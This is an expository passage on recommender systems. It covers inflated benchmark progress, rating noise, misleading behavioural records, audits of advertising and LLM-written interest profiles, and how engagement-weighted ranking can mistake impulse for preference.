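The prize gave every team the same data and the same baseline to beat. Academic researchers who propose a new model usually choose their own data and baselines, which has made progress hard to judge.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences held between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They compared those seven with properly tuned simple methods, such as finding people with similar histories. Six often lost to the simple methods. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

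Collaborative Memory Networks, one of the models that simpler methods beat, had a hit rate at 5 of 80.7% on a collection of scientists' saved papers, while a method that looks for similar users achieved 82.1%. On ratings from the consumer review site Epinions, the network scored 42.0%, while a list of the most popular items, identical for everyone, scored 54.3%. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found in an extended follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

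Uneven tuning is a large part of the explanation. Every model has settings such as the regularization strength λ, and researchers have more reason to adjust them carefully for their own model than for its rivals. In *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), tuning raised the recall at 20 of SASRec, a transformer from 2018, by about 0.04 to 0.389. The paper's own new model scored 0.374, so it would have appeared better than SASRec if SASRec had been run with its published settings.

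Replications from 2025 suggest these habits have persisted. Shehzad and colleagues looked at 13 recent papers on "intent-aware" recommenders, which are designed to infer why a person is visiting a shop or an app. They got the code running for five, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five did worse than at least one traditional model. They also found that in one dataset that came with a model called KGIN, test answers had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users.

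Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, tested four recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. At least one existing method matched or beat each of them. They suspect that diffusion suits the task poorly, because such models are good at generating many plausible histories, while the test rewards a nearly fixed list of best guesses. In the earlier replications they review, some graph neural networks did beat traditional models on some datasets. Hu and colleagues' 2008 method, which uses confidence weights, remained competitive with much newer models when researchers tuned it well.

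Researchers have since examined recommenders built on language models in a similar way. In *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) reproduced eight systems that generate the identifier of the next item, and tested them on new users and new items. Accuracy fell moderately for new users but often collapsed for new items. Larger models helped only slightly. Identifying items by their titles raised accuracy on new items several-fold but worsened predictions for familiar ones. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that SASRec beat every system of this kind in its comparison except the one the paper introduces.

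Some recent results can be reproduced. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) did so for a recommender that works from written descriptions of users' tastes, although two of the models in the original comparison had no usable code. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the reproducibility papers accepted by the field's main conference from 2020 to 2025. They found more openness about code and data, but the papers relied on the same few datasets, algorithms and tests as the rest of the field.

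Large neural models may still be useful to Netflix or YouTube. Academic datasets are often small (the largest in one comparison that Benigni and colleagues cite had little more than half a million interactions), and a company with billions of events may get more from a complicated model. But a reported improvement of a few percent on public data may mostly reflect how carefully the competing models were tuned.

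### People who disagree with themselves

Even a perfect model would make errors, because people do not always give the same film the same rating twice. While building one of the first video recommenders in 1995, Will Hill and colleagues at Bellcore, a telephone research company, asked some early users to rate the same films again about six weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83.

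Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver ran a more thorough study in 2009. They had 118 people rate 100 films on three occasions. The RMSE between ratings from two occasions ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars, depending on which occasions and ratings they compared. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about films they rated in the middle.

Researchers call the resulting limit on accuracy the "magic barrier". Suppose each rating is a stable opinion *t* plus random noise *e* with standard deviation σ. A perfect model would predict *t* every time, so its RMSE would be σ. Two ratings of the same film by the same person differ by *e*₁ − *e*₂. If the two errors are independent, the variance of that difference is 2σ², so the RMSE between the ratings is √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. A perfect model would therefore predict a person's rating more accurately than their own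 previous rating does, because the previous rating contains noise too. The usual summary, that no model can predict people's ratings better than people can repeat them, is nearly right but overstates the minimum error.

Dividing the 2009 figures by √2 puts the barrier between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. The Netflix winner's error was 0.857. If Netflix's customers were as inconsistent as these volunteers, noise would account for between about a fifth and just under half of the winner's squared error, and the rest could in principle be reduced.

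That estimate is rough. Someone who remembers giving a film four stars may repeat the rating to be consistent, which makes the noise look smaller, while real changes of opinion make it look larger. Some of the apparent noise may also have causes that a better model could learn, such as a person's tendency to rate more harshly late at night.

Predictions of what people choose have a similar limit on their accuracy. The best guess about which genre Steck's viewer will play next, based only on her genre proportions, is wrong 30% of the time, and those errors do not mean that the model's estimate of her tastes is wrong.

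### When the record describes somebody else

Random noise makes a model's score worse. Other faults in the records can make it better, because they are regular enough to predict.

If a mother has watched 60 thrillers and her son 140 cartoons on the same account, a model that always predicts a cartoon is right about the account 70% of the time but never right about the mother. The test cannot reveal this problem because the hidden records come from the same account as the training records. If the boy watches the same programme every Saturday at seven, his viewing is easier to predict and the score rises. Separate profiles help only if the family switches between them, and a living-room television often stays on whichever profile somebody used last.

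Gifts cause a different problem, because the purchase is real but reflects someone else's needs. If a man buys a pram for his sister, a shop may reasonably but wrongly infer that he has a baby at home and show him nappies. If he later buys her nappies too, the test will count the prediction as a success. Counting it that way is reasonable for a shop that wants to sell nappies, but it doesn't show that the shop understands his interests.

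DGCF, one of the models that Shehzad and colleagues tested, was built to separate a person's different intentions. Its designers gave shopping for others as an example of an intention that ordinary recommenders ignore. With its designers' settings, its recall at 20 on one dataset was 0.133, well below the published 0.179. Better settings raised it to 0.173, but a simple method based on random walks between users and items achieved 0.183. The idea may still be sound, but these clicks and purchases have no label showing whom they were for, and DGCF's more complex network did not make up for that.

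One-off needs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Lena's searches for knee exercises were useful for a few weeks, until her father recovered. Someone who has just bought a washing machine is unlikely to need another, but a similarity measure will tend to find more washing machines because the same shoppers looked at several before choosing one. A sequence model can learn that interest in washing machines ends with a purchase, if enough histories show it. Learning when the need for knee exercises ends is harder, because the log doesn't record when the knee got better.

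Many users suspect that their records mislead in this way. In a survey of readers of CSDN, a large Chinese website for software developers, 43% complained that incidental actions had seriously affected their recommendations (Zou, Sun and colleagues, *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, 2026).

### Content people merely put up with

Zou and colleagues mainly study records that belong to the right person but still misstate her taste. They use "tolerance" to describe someone starting a video or opening a product page out of curiosity, continuing after it stops appealing to her, and ending up uninterested. A system that treats every click as a success will recommend more items like it.

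Two surveys received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, about 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation because they were unsure whether it interested them. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt their time had been wasted when they spent a long while on something and then found it uninteresting. As many as 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening, although people often threaten to leave platforms and then stay. The respondents were also more technically minded than most users.

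Zou and colleagues looked for signs of tolerance in the logs of Taobao, a shopping service, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. On Taobao, the signs were clicks that led to no purchase, favourite or addition to the basket. On Kuaishou, they were people watching a smaller share of each video than usual. On both platforms, people who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next.

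The Taobao result is weaker than it looks. The study measures activity by the number of items clicked, and tolerance by the number of those clicks that led to nothing further. Someone who browsed unusually heavily one week would score high on both, and would probably click less the next week whether or not she had been disappointed. A short view is also an imperfect sign of disappointment, since a cook who needs one step of a recipe may leave satisfied after ten seconds.

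Their field study avoids the first problem by changing the recommender and comparing the result with a control group. It ran on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users, whose ranking model had counted any click as a positive example. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the viewer watched a larger share of the video than her average. For two groups of 80,000 users, the model treated shorter views as rejections. For two other groups, it treated them as weak positives, with less weight the further a view fell below the person's average. Each test lasted seven days.

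Next-day retention, the share of one day's users who return the next, rose by a reported average of 0.67% and 0.36% in the first two groups, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the other two. Daily results varied widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% in the third group. An ordinary significance test on any one group's seven days would not rule out chance. Still, all four averages were positive and retention rose on 21 of the 28 days, so a small real gain seems likely. The results don't show which of the two treatments works better.

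Time spent on the platform fell by between 1.2% and 1.8% in three of the groups and barely changed in the fourth. A company that judged the new model by watch time would have called it a failure. Zou and colleagues think viewers were wasting less time, which is plausible, but viewers in the field study were not asked. People can also come back out of habit, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning from actions or from ratings

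In 2017, Zhao and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations, with 1,508 users who took part for at least a month. They randomly assigned each user to one of six recommenders. Two used the same kind of matrix factorization, but one learned to predict star ratings and the other learned to predict positive actions. Positive actions were giving a film at least four stars, clicking for details or adding it to a wishlist, while low ratings and clicks on "not interested" counted as negative. A third blended these two recommenders' predictions and adjusted the mixture as users responded.

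| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further recommendation pages per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Training on actions roughly doubled the rate of positive responses on the front page, but the rate of negative ones rose even faster. People also browsed far more pages, and across the experiment, users who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. Some of the browsing was people still looking for something to watch, so it shouldn't all be read as enthusiasm. The blend kept most of the extra positive responses without a significant increase in browsing.

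The satisfaction scores did not differ significantly, but with only about 60 responses to each question for each recommender, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The experiment gives better evidence that what the recommenders were built to predict changed how people behaved, even though both used the same kind of model and the same catalogue.

Offline scores would not have revealed the 74% increase in browsing. The rating model had an RMSE of 0.957 stars. The action model had an AUC of 0.703, meaning it ranked a film the user acted on above one she did not about 70% of the time. In *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, a report on a 2024 expert seminar, edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, Jürgen Ziegler notes that accuracy measures may correlate only weakly with the quality users perceive.

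A good score shows that a model can predict the behaviour its log records, mostly among items the system had already selected to show. A recommender that couldn't do this would probably be useless. But if the model's first choice for Lena is a choral concert that YouTube has never shown her, it counts as a miss, even if she would have loved it. Another crash compilation would count as a hit if she watched one that night.

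## How accurately inferred interest lists describe people

A recommender system can predict what someone will watch without naming any of their interests, but checking how accurately it describes them requires a readable list. Researchers began with advertising profiles because Google, Facebook and a few other companies had set up pages where people could look up the interests assigned to them.

### Audits of advertising profiles

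For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues collected 220 people's profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Of these people, 82 were students in Pakistan and the rest lived in the United States. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person, compared with nine for eXelate. Entre Ríos, a province of Argentina, was one of the ten most common interests on Facebook.

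Each participant rated 20 randomly chosen interests from their own Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles on a five-point scale. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the items they rated. Even when a rating in the middle of the scale counted as interest, more than half of the participants were interested in fewer than half of their items.

The companies' profiles of the same person also differed widely. Facebook's lists were long enough to include most of the interests on the other companies' lists, but any two of those other lists typically overlapped by a quarter or less. Recent browsing could explain at most about 9% of the interests in a typical Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate profile. BlueKai also took data from banks, loyalty cards and other brokers, so some of the interests it listed may have come from purchases in physical shops.

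In 2022, Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das studied how wrong interests get onto Facebook's list. They opened 14 new accounts, carried out planned activities on each and tracked what Facebook inferred. According to NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to infer an interest. Facebook also seemed to ignore context, so someone who posted about hating green cheese might start seeing ads for it. The researchers found 33.22% of the inferred interests inaccurate or irrelevant. Because test accounts have no tastes of their own, the more useful figure comes from the 146 real users they recruited next. Those users said that 29.3% of their listed interests did not interest them.

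Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues ran a larger audit in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (2024). They had 154 people from 25 countries rate 45,310 interests from one to five stars, without knowing which company had assigned each one. They included nonsense interests such as "Nr mgnqpyq 70" to catch anyone clicking at random. They counted four or five stars as relevant and one or two as irrelevant.

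| Source of the list | Typical number of interests | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42.0% | 37.9% |
| Google | 43 | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Facebook | 317 | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.7% | 48.4% |
| Simple browsing method | 25 | 46.7% | 34.2% |

The last row is a method the researchers built for comparison. It lists the 25 most common topics among the websites a person visited in the past two months, and it beat all four companies. Part of its advantage may be that people readily accept broad topics such as "music". Participants gave higher ratings to interests that a company had assigned to more people, especially on Facebook and Twitter. Longer profiles also had a larger share of irrelevant interests.

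Sabir's finding that about 30% of Facebook's interests were wrong looks much more favorable than Caravaca and colleagues' finding that only 39% were relevant. But 29.5% of the Facebook interests in the later audit were rated one star, almost the same as Sabir's figure. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the studies differ less in what they found about Facebook than in how they counted interests that people felt lukewarm about.

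Google is much more accurate on demographic facts. *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) followed the advertising profiles of 158 people for a week and found that Google had the right gender for 95% and the right age band for 89%. Caravaca and colleagues found similar accuracy for gender (94%) but lower accuracy for age (84%), parenthood (73%) and relationship status (62%). Many people give Google their gender and date of birth when they open an account, so accuracy on those two is weak evidence that it can infer interests. The interests also kept changing. In Reitinger and colleagues' study, the number of entries in a typical person's profile changed 28 times in the week, so the result of an audit that checks a profile only once may depend on when it checks.

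A list can also be right because it is vague. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, asked 170 people to label some of their own past searches, videos and map lookups with the interests they thought Google would infer. Only 21% of those labels appeared in Google's own list. Many of the missing labels were specific, such as a particular sports team where Google listed only "sports". When participants then saw Google's list, most found it at least somewhat accurate, and many thought it too generic to worry about. The 21% doesn't measure how many real interests Google found, because participants were guessing at Google's reasoning. But the study does show that people can approve of a list that leaves out most of the detail they would have included.

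### Why a feed's profile is a different object

Companies build advertising profiles so that advertisers can choose an audience, for example people aged 30 to 45 in New York who like Italian food. Each extra label makes a person eligible for more campaigns, which gives the company some reason to add labels generously. A wrong label usually wastes one of the advertiser's advertisements.

An audit of an advertising interest list is poor evidence about the profile behind a feed, and vice versa. The feed's profile has to help find the next video. It comes mainly from what a person does on the service, and it is used alongside the unlabelled user representation. If Facebook's advertising list includes steak sauce among Lena's interests, her feed doesn't necessarily show much of it. The two can still share data, as Twitter's keywords could serve both advertisements and recommendations.

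Advertising systems do not use all their labels equally. Caravaca and colleagues collected 1,477 advertisements that reached participants because of a listed interest. On Facebook, 61.5% of the interests behind those advertisements had four or five stars, compared with 38.6% of all the interests on people's lists. Caravaca and colleagues conclude that the companies can tell which interests are relevant and keep this from users. They may be right, but advertisers choosing large audiences would also produce some of the gap, because participants liked popular interests better. The interests that Facebook advertisers targeted had a median audience of 180 million people, compared with 50 million for all assigned interests.

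### How a language model writes a profile

Older systems mostly chose labels from a fixed menu, such as Google's advertising menu of about 2,450. A language model can write its own labels, such as "sourdough for beginners", but it can also write a plausible one that doesn't describe the person at all. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google builds profiles this way for a video service with billions of users. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook, including for Instagram's "Your Algorithm". The two systems differ in detail but take similar steps in roughly the same order.

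The system first groups the history by topic. In one version of Google's method, each video has words and two-word phrases weighted from 0 to 1 by how well they describe it. The system goes through the history from oldest to newest and compares each video with the average of each existing group. It measures their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a new video has "knee" at 0.8 and "exercise" at 0.6, and an existing group has "exercise" at 0.8 and "yoga" at 0.6. Both vectors have length 1 and share only "exercise", so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the knee video would start a new group. Finally, the system drops groups with too few videos.

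Next, a language model generates a list of interests from the grouped history. Wang and colleagues found that video titles worked better than descriptions, which are full of promotional text and music credits. Grouping the titles first also made the labels more specific. The model produced only "bengali tv shows" from one viewer's ungrouped history, but listed the individual series when the history was grouped. Running a large model for everyone would cost too much, so Google trained a small one to imitate a large one's summaries. This training makes the small model's labels resemble the large model's, even if the people described would disagree with both.

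Google also has the model suggest new topics related to each interest it has found. These suggestions are more recommendations than claims about what the person already likes.

Meta then checks each proposed interest against the person's history. The system converts the phrase into a vector and looks for past events close to it, using both the content of the posts and patterns in what people engage with together. The events it finds are the interest's support, and it discards the interest if it finds too few. If two phrases have largely the same support, they are probably duplicates for this person, even if they would mean different things for someone else. The system also uses the kind and recency of the supporting events to rank the interests.

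The check is imperfect. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge the matches between events and interests, and it accepted 77.2% of them, so some interests will have passed partly because of posts that had little to do with them. The model's judgments matched human labels at least 93% of the time on a small test set of 137 pairs.

Further filters remove sensitive or prohibited topics, and Google's system keeps a person's previous profile if the new one fails its safety check. Meta then displays a ranked subset of the remaining interests. As new activity arrives, Meta adds interests and drops old ones when the evidence for them weakens.

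Under a rule like Meta's, an invented interest in Lena's profile, such as wine tasting, would probably fail for lack of evidence. An interest in dashcam crashes would pass easily because she watched four videos of them in one evening, but watching them doesn't prove that they interest her.

### Whether a label fits, and whether anyone wants more

Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of people in the United States who had used the video service in the previous week. They grouped each person's recent viewing, had a language model label the groups and picked one group at random. They then showed the person three videos from that group and asked whether the person remembered watching them. Those who did rated the label. Over 80% said it summarized the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% expressed a strong interest in seeing more on the topic.

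These results measure how well a label fits the videos a person watched and how interested that person is in more, which can differ. Anyone who had watched the same three videos as Lena that evening could judge that "Dashcam car crashes" was an excellent label for them, but only Lena can say whether she wants more, and she might prefer never to see another. If everyone answered both questions, at least 9% of respondents thought the label fitted closely but were not strongly interested in more. The real share could be higher, because some people may have wanted more videos on a topic whose label fitted badly.

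The 71% figure is based on stated preferences, like Lena's survey answer that she wanted science documentaries, so it also doesn't show what people would endorse on reflection.

The survey's design also hid some errors. People who did not remember the videos never rated the label, so the survey left out much of the viewing that had made no impression on them. Lena, for example, would have had trouble recalling the compilation she slept through. Because each person judged only one label, the survey could not show whether the system had missed that person's main interests. Wang and colleagues list missed main interests among the common causes of dissatisfaction, along with outdated interests, repetitive labels and interests inferred from occasional viewing.

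In a separate comparison, 57% of users preferred the model's labels to topics from an older method that used a database of known subjects, and another 20% rated them equal. This is good evidence that the new labels read better. In a live test, adding the written profiles raised watch time by 0.04%, so they also carried a little information that the existing recommender lacked. Unlike the survey, that test grouped videos by how they looked and sounded, which had given worse summaries in earlier trials. The survey may therefore overstate the quality of the live system's labels.

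### What users rejected in Meta's profiles

Guo and colleagues asked people directly about the interests that Meta displays to them. The 393 users rated 7,261 interests, about 18 each, and judged about 88.5% of them accurate, which is a good result for a list inferred automatically from people's scrolling.

For 41% of the interests they rejected, people said they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. Another 29% were passing interests, 21% reflected no personal interest, and about 9% had other explanations. The three main reasons account for about 5%, 3% and 2% of all the interests displayed.

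A stricter check against the history would do little about the 41%, because the person did watch the videos behind those interests. Users here reported their lack of interest themselves, whereas Zou and colleagues had to infer it from click records.

Passing interests are harder to call mistakes, because "knee exercises" was a fair entry for Lena while her father was recovering. A system that dropped inactive interests faster would remove it sooner, but it would also lose the interests she returns to each year.

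It is also unclear what some people meant by "accurate". Lena might accept "dashcam car crashes" because she watches them, or reject it because she wishes she didn't. A single yes-or-no rating can't show whether she was judging the entry as a description of her habits or as an interest she endorses. Most entries on most lists probably don't raise this conflict, so the ambiguity may not have changed the total much. But a high average is weak evidence of accuracy for the entries where a person's habits and wishes do conflict.

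### What a short list leaves out

The 88.5% figure measures precision, the share of listed interests that are right. Recall is the share of a person's real interests that the list includes. If Lena has ten interests and her list has five entries, four of them right, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A company can usually raise precision by listing only the interests it is surest of. Users will then see few mistakes and may not think about what is missing.

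Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing how many supporting events an interest needed for the system to keep it. They compared the results with a reference list for each person.

| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

If there are 1,000 reference interests and each correct entry matches one of them, the system with no filter keeps about 462 matching entries and 199 others. Requiring one event removes 47 of the matching entries and 57 of the others, which seems reasonable. Requiring three events instead of one removes another 58 of the others but also another 128 matching entries, so most of what the stricter rule discards is correct, at least by this standard.

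Meta chose three events because it prioritized precision for the interests it displays. That makes sense for a list people will read, since a wrong entry is annoying and a missing one is easy to overlook. It makes less sense if someone treats the list as a full account of a person. Users can also add an interest themselves, and Meta has run separate experiments on whether such edits change the feed.

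A language model wrote the reference lists, however, so these figures measure how well two automated inferences about a person agree. When the reference list omitted a real interest, the system got no credit for finding it. When both lists omitted it, as they would omit Lena's choir if she never looked up choral music, recall didn't fall. The 77.4% therefore doesn't conflict with the 88.5% from users, and 28.7% is not the share of people's real interests that Meta lists.

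In a separate test, Guo and colleagues had users confirm proposed interests and add any that were missing, then compared the first ten interests from several language models with the corrected lists. Meta's small specialized model had a precision of 81% and a recall of 29%, while an older Meta model had 57% and 13%. These figures describe the models' raw suggestions, before the check for supporting events and the choice of what to display.

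The ten-entry cutoff accounts for much of the low recall. At 81% precision, about eight of the ten entries are correct, and if those eight are 29% of the total, a typical person had around 28 interests on the reference list. Even a perfect list of ten would cover only about 36% of them. On complete profiles, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.55 for Meta's model. Gemini was only slightly worse on the first ten entries, and Meta estimated that it cost about 216 times as much to run as a model the size of Meta's.

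Asking users to fill the gaps is clearly better than asking another model, but people are better at recognizing their interests than at listing them. Someone shown a page of suggestions will tick the ones that look right, add one or two and stop. The reference list therefore probably leans towards interests the models had already proposed, which would make the models' recall look higher than it is.

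Meta also reported that only 54.4% of the events in people's histories matched at least one interest that the system kept, which gives a rough idea of how much behaviour a profile leaves unexplained. Some of the remaining events must be accidental views or involve things nobody cares about, which a good profile should ignore. Others may reflect interests too small or too new to have three events behind them.

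### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Studies found strong interest in 27% of entries in 2019, about 40% relevant in 2024 and 88.5% accurate in 2026. The differences between these figures don't measure how much the lists improved, because the studies asked different questions about different lists. Language models probably have made the lists better, as the gap between Meta's old and new models suggests.

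The wording of the questions could by itself explain much of the difference between the two studies' accuracy figures. In Caravaca and colleagues' audit, where people rated interests for relevance, 39% of the interests on Facebook's list count as correct if the threshold is four stars, 56% if it is three, and about 70% if anything above one star is enough. Guo and colleagues asked whether an interest was accurate, and a person may well say yes to an interest they would give only three stars for relevance.

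Measured accuracy also depends on which entries people are shown. The advertising audits drew on everything the companies disclosed, which for Facebook often meant hundreds of interests, including some it may hardly have used. Meta's reviewers each saw about 18 interests, after the system had filtered and ranked them. Facebook would presumably have scored better in 2019 if it had displayed only its best 18 advertising interests. None of these studies could cover interests that a company had inferred but not displayed. Reitinger and colleagues found that sensitive topics made up 3% of a typical person's interests on Google's list, but 9% of those that their own software inferred from the same person's browsing. Google may have inferred fewer sensitive interests, or it may have left some out of the display.

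Google and Meta also ran the recent studies on their own systems. The results may still be right, and both companies reported unflattering details, such as the reasons for rejection. But they chose the questions, the entries and what to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the tests without access to the same histories. An independent study could have people write down their interests before seeing any list, then ask them the same questions about their advertising profile and the profile behind their feed. Lena would write "choir" near the top, and the researchers could check whether either company had inferred that interest.

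## Why ranking by engagement can mistake impulse for preference

Social networks such as X rank each post by a weighted sum of the probabilities that their models predict:

score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that this user takes action *a*, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code X has published for its For You feed, counts about sixty such predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. X then adjusts the total, for example by lowering it for repeated posts from the same author.

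Suppose Lena follows two people on X. One posts a photo of a loaf, which she has a 30% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The other posts a complaint about cyclists, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 2% chance of replying to. Counting only likes, weighted at 0.5, and replies, weighted at 5, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.20 and the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the photo ranks first. But X can raise the reply weight to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. If both people follow Lena back, the photo scores 0.35 and the complaint 0.45. The order reverses even though Lena is no more likely than before to like or reply to either post.

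The weights multiply predictions about one reader, not counts of reports and likes, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. The large negative weight on reports partly makes up for their rarity. Still, a one-in-a-thousand chance that Lena would report the photo would lower its score by 0.234 points, which is more than its original score.

Companies choose these weights and revise them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* gives weights from 2023, when a reply counted as much as 54 likes, compared with ten now. None of the published actions measures whether someone was glad to have read the post. Lena might reply to the complaint because she is fond of her friend or because she is furious.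 Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

A company that treats the score as a measure of what Lena wants is assuming that people's likely actions reveal their preferences.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when that assumption fails. The platform in the model aims to make its users as happy as possible, but it can see only how long they stay.

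They describe a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which they call system 1 and system 2. This is a simple way to represent conflicting motives, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. A session works like this:

- After each item, there is a probability *p* that it appealed to the impulsive self. If it did, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
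- After each item, there is a probability *q* that the deliberate self still gains from the next one. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- While the deliberate self is still gaining, an item is worth *v* on average. Every item, wanted or not, takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
- The session ends once the deliberate self has had enough and the latest item fails to appeal to the impulsive self.

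The expected length has two parts. Let *L* be the expected number of items the deliberate self wants. There is always a first item, and with probability *q* the situation then repeats, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). Let *M* be the expected number of extra items after that. With probability *p* there is one, and then the situation repeats, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Together,

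session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user gains *v* from each wanted item and gives up *W* for every item, so

net value = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

Kleinberg and colleagues write the net value in the equivalent form (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). (One sentence in their paper gives *q* as the chance that the deliberate self is done, but their equations use 1 − q for that chance.) In their model, the deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it can foresee the extra items. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away, and both the length and the value are zero.

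With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these averages:

| Case | q | p | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Stronger impulse | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer interest | 12/13 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Very strong impulse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 if she visits | −4 if she visits |

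If a platform strengthens a user's impulse to keep watching, her average session grows from 11 items to 14. It grows by the same amount if the platform finds videos that hold her interest for longer. The first change removes three-quarters of the benefit she was getting, while the second makes her better off. A user who foresees that watching will leave her worse off than not watching doesn't open the app.

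If the platform keeps raising *p* from the starting point, sessions get longer until *p* reaches 5/6, where the average session is 15 items and its net value is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the platform would see her sessions grow steadily and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only *p* changes, so the platform gets its best result by its own measure when she gains nothing on net.

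Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful, though, because the features that make a video hard to resist may also make it better. Suppose *q* stays at 0.9 and *v* rises with *p*, as v = 1.3 + 0.4p. With no impulsive pull, a session is worth 3. Its value peaks at 4 when p = 0.5. Sessions are longest at a *p* of about 0.87, where their value has fallen to zero. A platform that followed session length would at first make sessions more valuable by increasing the pull, but it couldn't tell from session length alone when to stop.

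Long sessions can also mislead for a reason that has little to do with impulse. If a physiotherapist spreads one exercise over twenty clips, *q* might rise to 0.95 while *v* falls to 1.1. With *p* still at 0.5, the average session is 21 items long and worth only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the longest sessions can fail to be the best ones only if the content has more impulsive pull, or if it holds the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item. When nothing has much impulsive pull and all items are worth about the same, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value.

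### Why a longer log doesn't settle it

In the model, a long enough record could distinguish the two 14-item cases in the table. Their averages match, but session lengths vary more in the second, with a standard deviation of 12.6 items compared with 10.5.

A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell *p* from *q*, because swapping them leaves the probability of each session length unchanged. Let *v* be 3, so that the user visits in both of the following cases. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, on average she wants ten items, watches 14 and gains 30 − 14 = 16. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, she wants only five, still watches 14 and gains 15 − 14 = 1. From a billion sessions, the platform could work out that one probability is 0.9 and the other 0.8, but not which is which. It also couldn't learn *v*, which doesn't affect the length of a session once she has decided to visit.

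A platform could also learn from other data, for example by asking people after a session how worthwhile it was. In the model, value eventually rises with session length if *q* is larger than *p*, because very long sessions are mostly ones the user wanted, and eventually falls if *p* is larger. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay, or count visits, since longer sessions with fewer visits suggest that people have begun to avoid the app.

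Changing a platform's design can also help separate impulse from preference. If many people leave as soon as a reminder to take a break interrupts them, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably appeals more to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about how breaks or autoplay affect people, which can't be derived from the data.

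Counting visits can mislead when users lack the foresight the model assumes. Someone who believes *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 4 from opening the app but loses 4. If she never corrects her estimate, she keeps coming back, and her visits look like approval. The model also leaves out habits, which Kleinberg and colleagues think may explain much of the overuse.

### Choosing the wrong video

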